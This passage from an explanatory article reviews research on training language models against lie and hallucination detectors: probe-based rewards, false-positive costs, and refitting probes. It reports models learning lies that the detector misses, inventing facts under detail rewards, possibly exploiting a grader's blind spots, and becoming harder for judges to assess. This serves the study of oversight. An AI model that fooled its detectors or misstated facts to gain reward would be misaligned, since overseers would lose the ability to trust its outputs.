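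With a detector recall of 99 percent, the share of answers that were undetected lies fell from 34 percent for the smallest Llama model to 14 percent for the largest, which has 405 billion parameters. The largest model's result comes from a single run, but the downward trend holds without it when recall is at least 80 percent. The exact percentages are less certain than the trend because GPT-4o decided which answers were lies, and it agreed with human labels only 86 percent of the time. Grading errors could account for a good part of the remaining 14 percent.

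Larger reward models were better at picking out undetected lies when detector recall was 80 percent or less. But larger language models also lied less before reinforcement learning began, and the limit on how much training could change them kept them close to that starting point. In most of the study's comparisons, the starting model's honesty and the reward model's preference for lies had effects of similar size. An operator should therefore measure the starting model's error rate as well as the detector's recall.

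#### Rejecting flagged answers without a second check

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested SOLiD-Defer, which gives every flagged answer a reward of −1 without sending it to the expert labeller. At a recall of 90 percent or more, it did about as well as the full procedure, with undetected lies making up roughly 10 to 20 percent of answers. In the 2025 study's main setting, SOLiD-Defer would need 6,000 expert labels instead of 54,600.

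A truthful answer that the probe wrongly flags also gets −1, so by the formula above, the labels would favour an undetected lie over that answer 95 percent of the time. In Cundy and Gleave's early tests, deception rose again when recall was above 90 percent, and they suggest that the growing number of false positives was the cause. Hollinsworth and colleagues found no harm from false positives, even when the detector flagged about half of the truthful answers.

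But they didn't measure how training affected the model's other abilities. A claim detector may wrongly flag obscure facts more often than familiar ones, so automatic rejection could teach the model to avoid obscure subjects. An adjudicator that clears true claims before training would reduce this risk.

#### When the detector's data don't match

The detector in the main experiments was trained on the same kind of conversations that the developer later used to train the checked model. For Llama and Qwen models with more than 1 billion parameters, it wrongly flagged fewer than 3 percent of truthful answers at a recall of 90 percent. This false positive rate could be much higher if the two sets of conversations were of different kinds.

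In one test, Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the detector on answers by frontier models and applied it to the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's own answers. At high recall, it flagged more than half of the truthful ones. In another test, they trained detectors on MASK, a separate honesty benchmark. For Qwen models, these detectors wrongly flagged more than 30 percent of truthful answers at 90 percent recall. If 5 percent of answers were lies, the costly labeller would then have to examine about 33 percent of all answers, compared with about 7 percent if the false-positive rate were 3 percent.

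The researchers also checked whether training had made the original probe obsolete. They fitted a new probe to the activations of the trained 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter Llama models. It gave the same rates of undetected deception as the original probe, within the variation between runs.

In a different test, however, the probes were nearly perfect at detecting lies the models were instructed to tell, but close to chance on lies the models told without instruction. The sample of uninstructed lies was small, but *Did you lie?* (2026), a study of lie detectors on models of many sizes, likewise warns that success on prompted lies may not carry over to lies that a model learns in training. This is another reason to fit a claim detector to errors the model made on its own.

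### Using probes to reward corrections

The interpretability company Goodfire has tried this kind of training on factual errors. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, trained Gemma-3-12B, an open-weight Google model, on prompts from the dataset behind the entity probes described earlier. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, used web search to label claims and judge attempted corrections. Probes on Gemma's activations then learned to imitate Gemini's verdicts, and the system used them as follows:

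1. One probe finds the factual claims in an answer, and another estimates the probability that each is false.
2. When a claim looks false, the system asks Gemma in a separate context whether to keep, retract or correct it.
3. A third probe scores retractions and a fourth scores corrections. The system multiplies this score by ratings of whether the reply is readable and on topic.
4. Reinforcement learning trains Gemma to write replies with high scores.

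When the finished system answers a question, it generates 32 replies for each suspicious claim, uses the probes to help choose the best, and inserts that reply into the answer before Gemma continues writing.

The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58 percent. Out of every 100 hallucinations by the original model:

- 10 disappeared because the trained model made fewer errors without any help.
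- 35 disappeared because the inserted corrections affected what the model wrote next.
- 13 disappeared because the model corrected or retracted them.
- 42 remained.

Only the 10 percent reduction in errors would remain if the operator trained the model and then switched the checker off. The untrained Gemma, with the same monitoring and inserted corrections, made roughly 31 percent fewer errors, so more than half of the total benefit did not require training. A 10 percent cut in errors would also save little of a cascade's budget, since most escalated claims are true.

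Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,818 computing rewards for the first 300 training steps. They estimate that using Gemini with web search instead would have cost $344,064, or about 90 times as much per rewarded reply. The comparison leaves out the cost of the Gemini labels that the probes needed before training could begin.

#### Why the probes read a frozen model

During training, the system passed each reply through a frozen copy of the original Gemma and applied the reward probes to that copy's activations, not to those of the model being trained. The probes therefore kept receiving the kind of activations they were fitted to, and the model being trained could raise its reward only by changing what it wrote.

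Prasad and colleagues conclude that, in this experiment, learning to correct errors was easier than evading the probes. They add that this might change with more training.

After training, the monitoring probes read the trained model's activations with a precision of 88 percent and a recall of 61 percent when the system did not insert corrections, and 85 percent and 56 percent when it did. The probes were still useful, but the paper doesn't report their recall in the same setting before training, so it is unclear whether they had become less accurate.

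In a direct comparison, the share of errors that the system fixed or retracted was almost the same whether the reward probes read the original model or the trained one. That result comes from one training run, but it means an operator may not have to keep a frozen copy of the original model running after training.

The system's recall was 56 percent, so it never tried to correct the other 44 percent of hallucinations. Of the hallucinations it detected, it corrected 22 percent, retracted 36 percent and handled the other 42 percent improperly.

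Gemini supplied the labels for the probes and also graded the final answers. If Gemini regularly accepts a certain kind of false claim, the model could have learned to make such claims without changing the measured improvement. Prasad and colleagues audited many of the labels by hand, which reduces this concern, but a different grader would give better evidence.

### Fewer errors or fewer claims?

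A model can also reduce its errors by saying less. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that models trained to avoid hallucinations sometimes put less information in their answers. Goodfire's model still made 63.4 factual claims per answer after training, compared with 63.6 before, though inserting corrections lowered the number to 59.1. In 1,000 comparisons without inserted corrections, Gemini preferred the trained model's answer 50.9 percent of the time, so there was no obvious loss of quality.

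An operator who can afford it could skip the probes and reward the model with the expensive checker's verdicts. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a binary reward based on whether the answer is consistent with retrieved documents. As in SOLiD, a KL penalty limits how far training can change the model. But full checks are slow, and *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) warns that rewarding factuality alone can have unintended results.

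An all-or-nothing reward is sensitive to false alarms. Suppose a checker examines each claim separately, wrongly marks 5 percent of true ones as false, and gives no reward to an answer with any marked claim. If its errors are independent, a completely accurate answer with 23 claims would lose its reward 69 percent of the time, while one with 5 claims would lose it 23 percent of the time. Training would favour short answers even if the model never made a mistake.

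The cascade in the million-claim example marks only 1 percent of true claims as false, which would lower these figures to 21 and 5 percent. Training on its verdicts would therefore push the model less toward saying little, but the cascade also misses more false claims than the adjudicator alone. An operator who trains on either set of verdicts should add a separate reward for useful detail and track the number of claims per answer.

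### Keeping the detector useful

Rewarding detail can also make a model less accurate. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-4B to write biographies and gave detail twice the weight of correctness. The model learned to invent facts, and the share of its claims that a reference text supported fell from 23 to 11 percent.

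The researchers' hallucination probe caught 68 percent of the bad answers in a test set before training, but only about 30 percent of those that emerged during training, and using it to intervene hardly helped. A stronger language-model judge with a lower threshold stopped the problem, and the share of supported claims rose to 32 percent. Wong and colleagues found more generally that a detector's accuracy before training poorly predicts how well it will work during training. They recommend high recall, even if it means more false positives. That advice makes sense when the rest of the reward strongly encourages detail, but without that encouragement it could make a model say too little.

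The developer can also refit the detector as the model changes. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) used probes as a training signal, reading the activations of the model being trained rather than those of a frozen copy. In tests on harmful requests, fixed probes soon stopped being useful, but continually refitted probes kept working. In a separate test on honesty, training with refitted probes raised Qwen3-14B's MASK score from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the probe's design. New probes fitted after training still detected dishonesty with an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99, about the same as before.

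*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives an extreme example of why refitting can matter. A probe fitted to a number-comparison task under one rule scored 1.0, but it scored 0 when the rule was reversed. A probe refitted under the reversed rule scored 1.0 again. The information was still in the activations, but the old probe's predictions were inverted.

Refitting the probes doesn't always require new labels. In the honesty experiment, the researchers ran the same labelled examples through the updated model and fitted the probes to its new activations. This corrects for changes in how the model represents familiar errors, but the old examples don't include kinds of error that appeared only after training, so an operator should also add some audited answers from the new model.

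Cundy and Gleave also recommend monitoring the trained model with a detector that played no part in labelling the training data. This is sensible, but a separate detector may not be independent of the one used for labelling. Wong and colleagues found that a model trained against one judge in a programming task also became harder for three other judges to assess. The operator should therefore also keep some audit labels out of training, as with the fixed reference sets described earlier.
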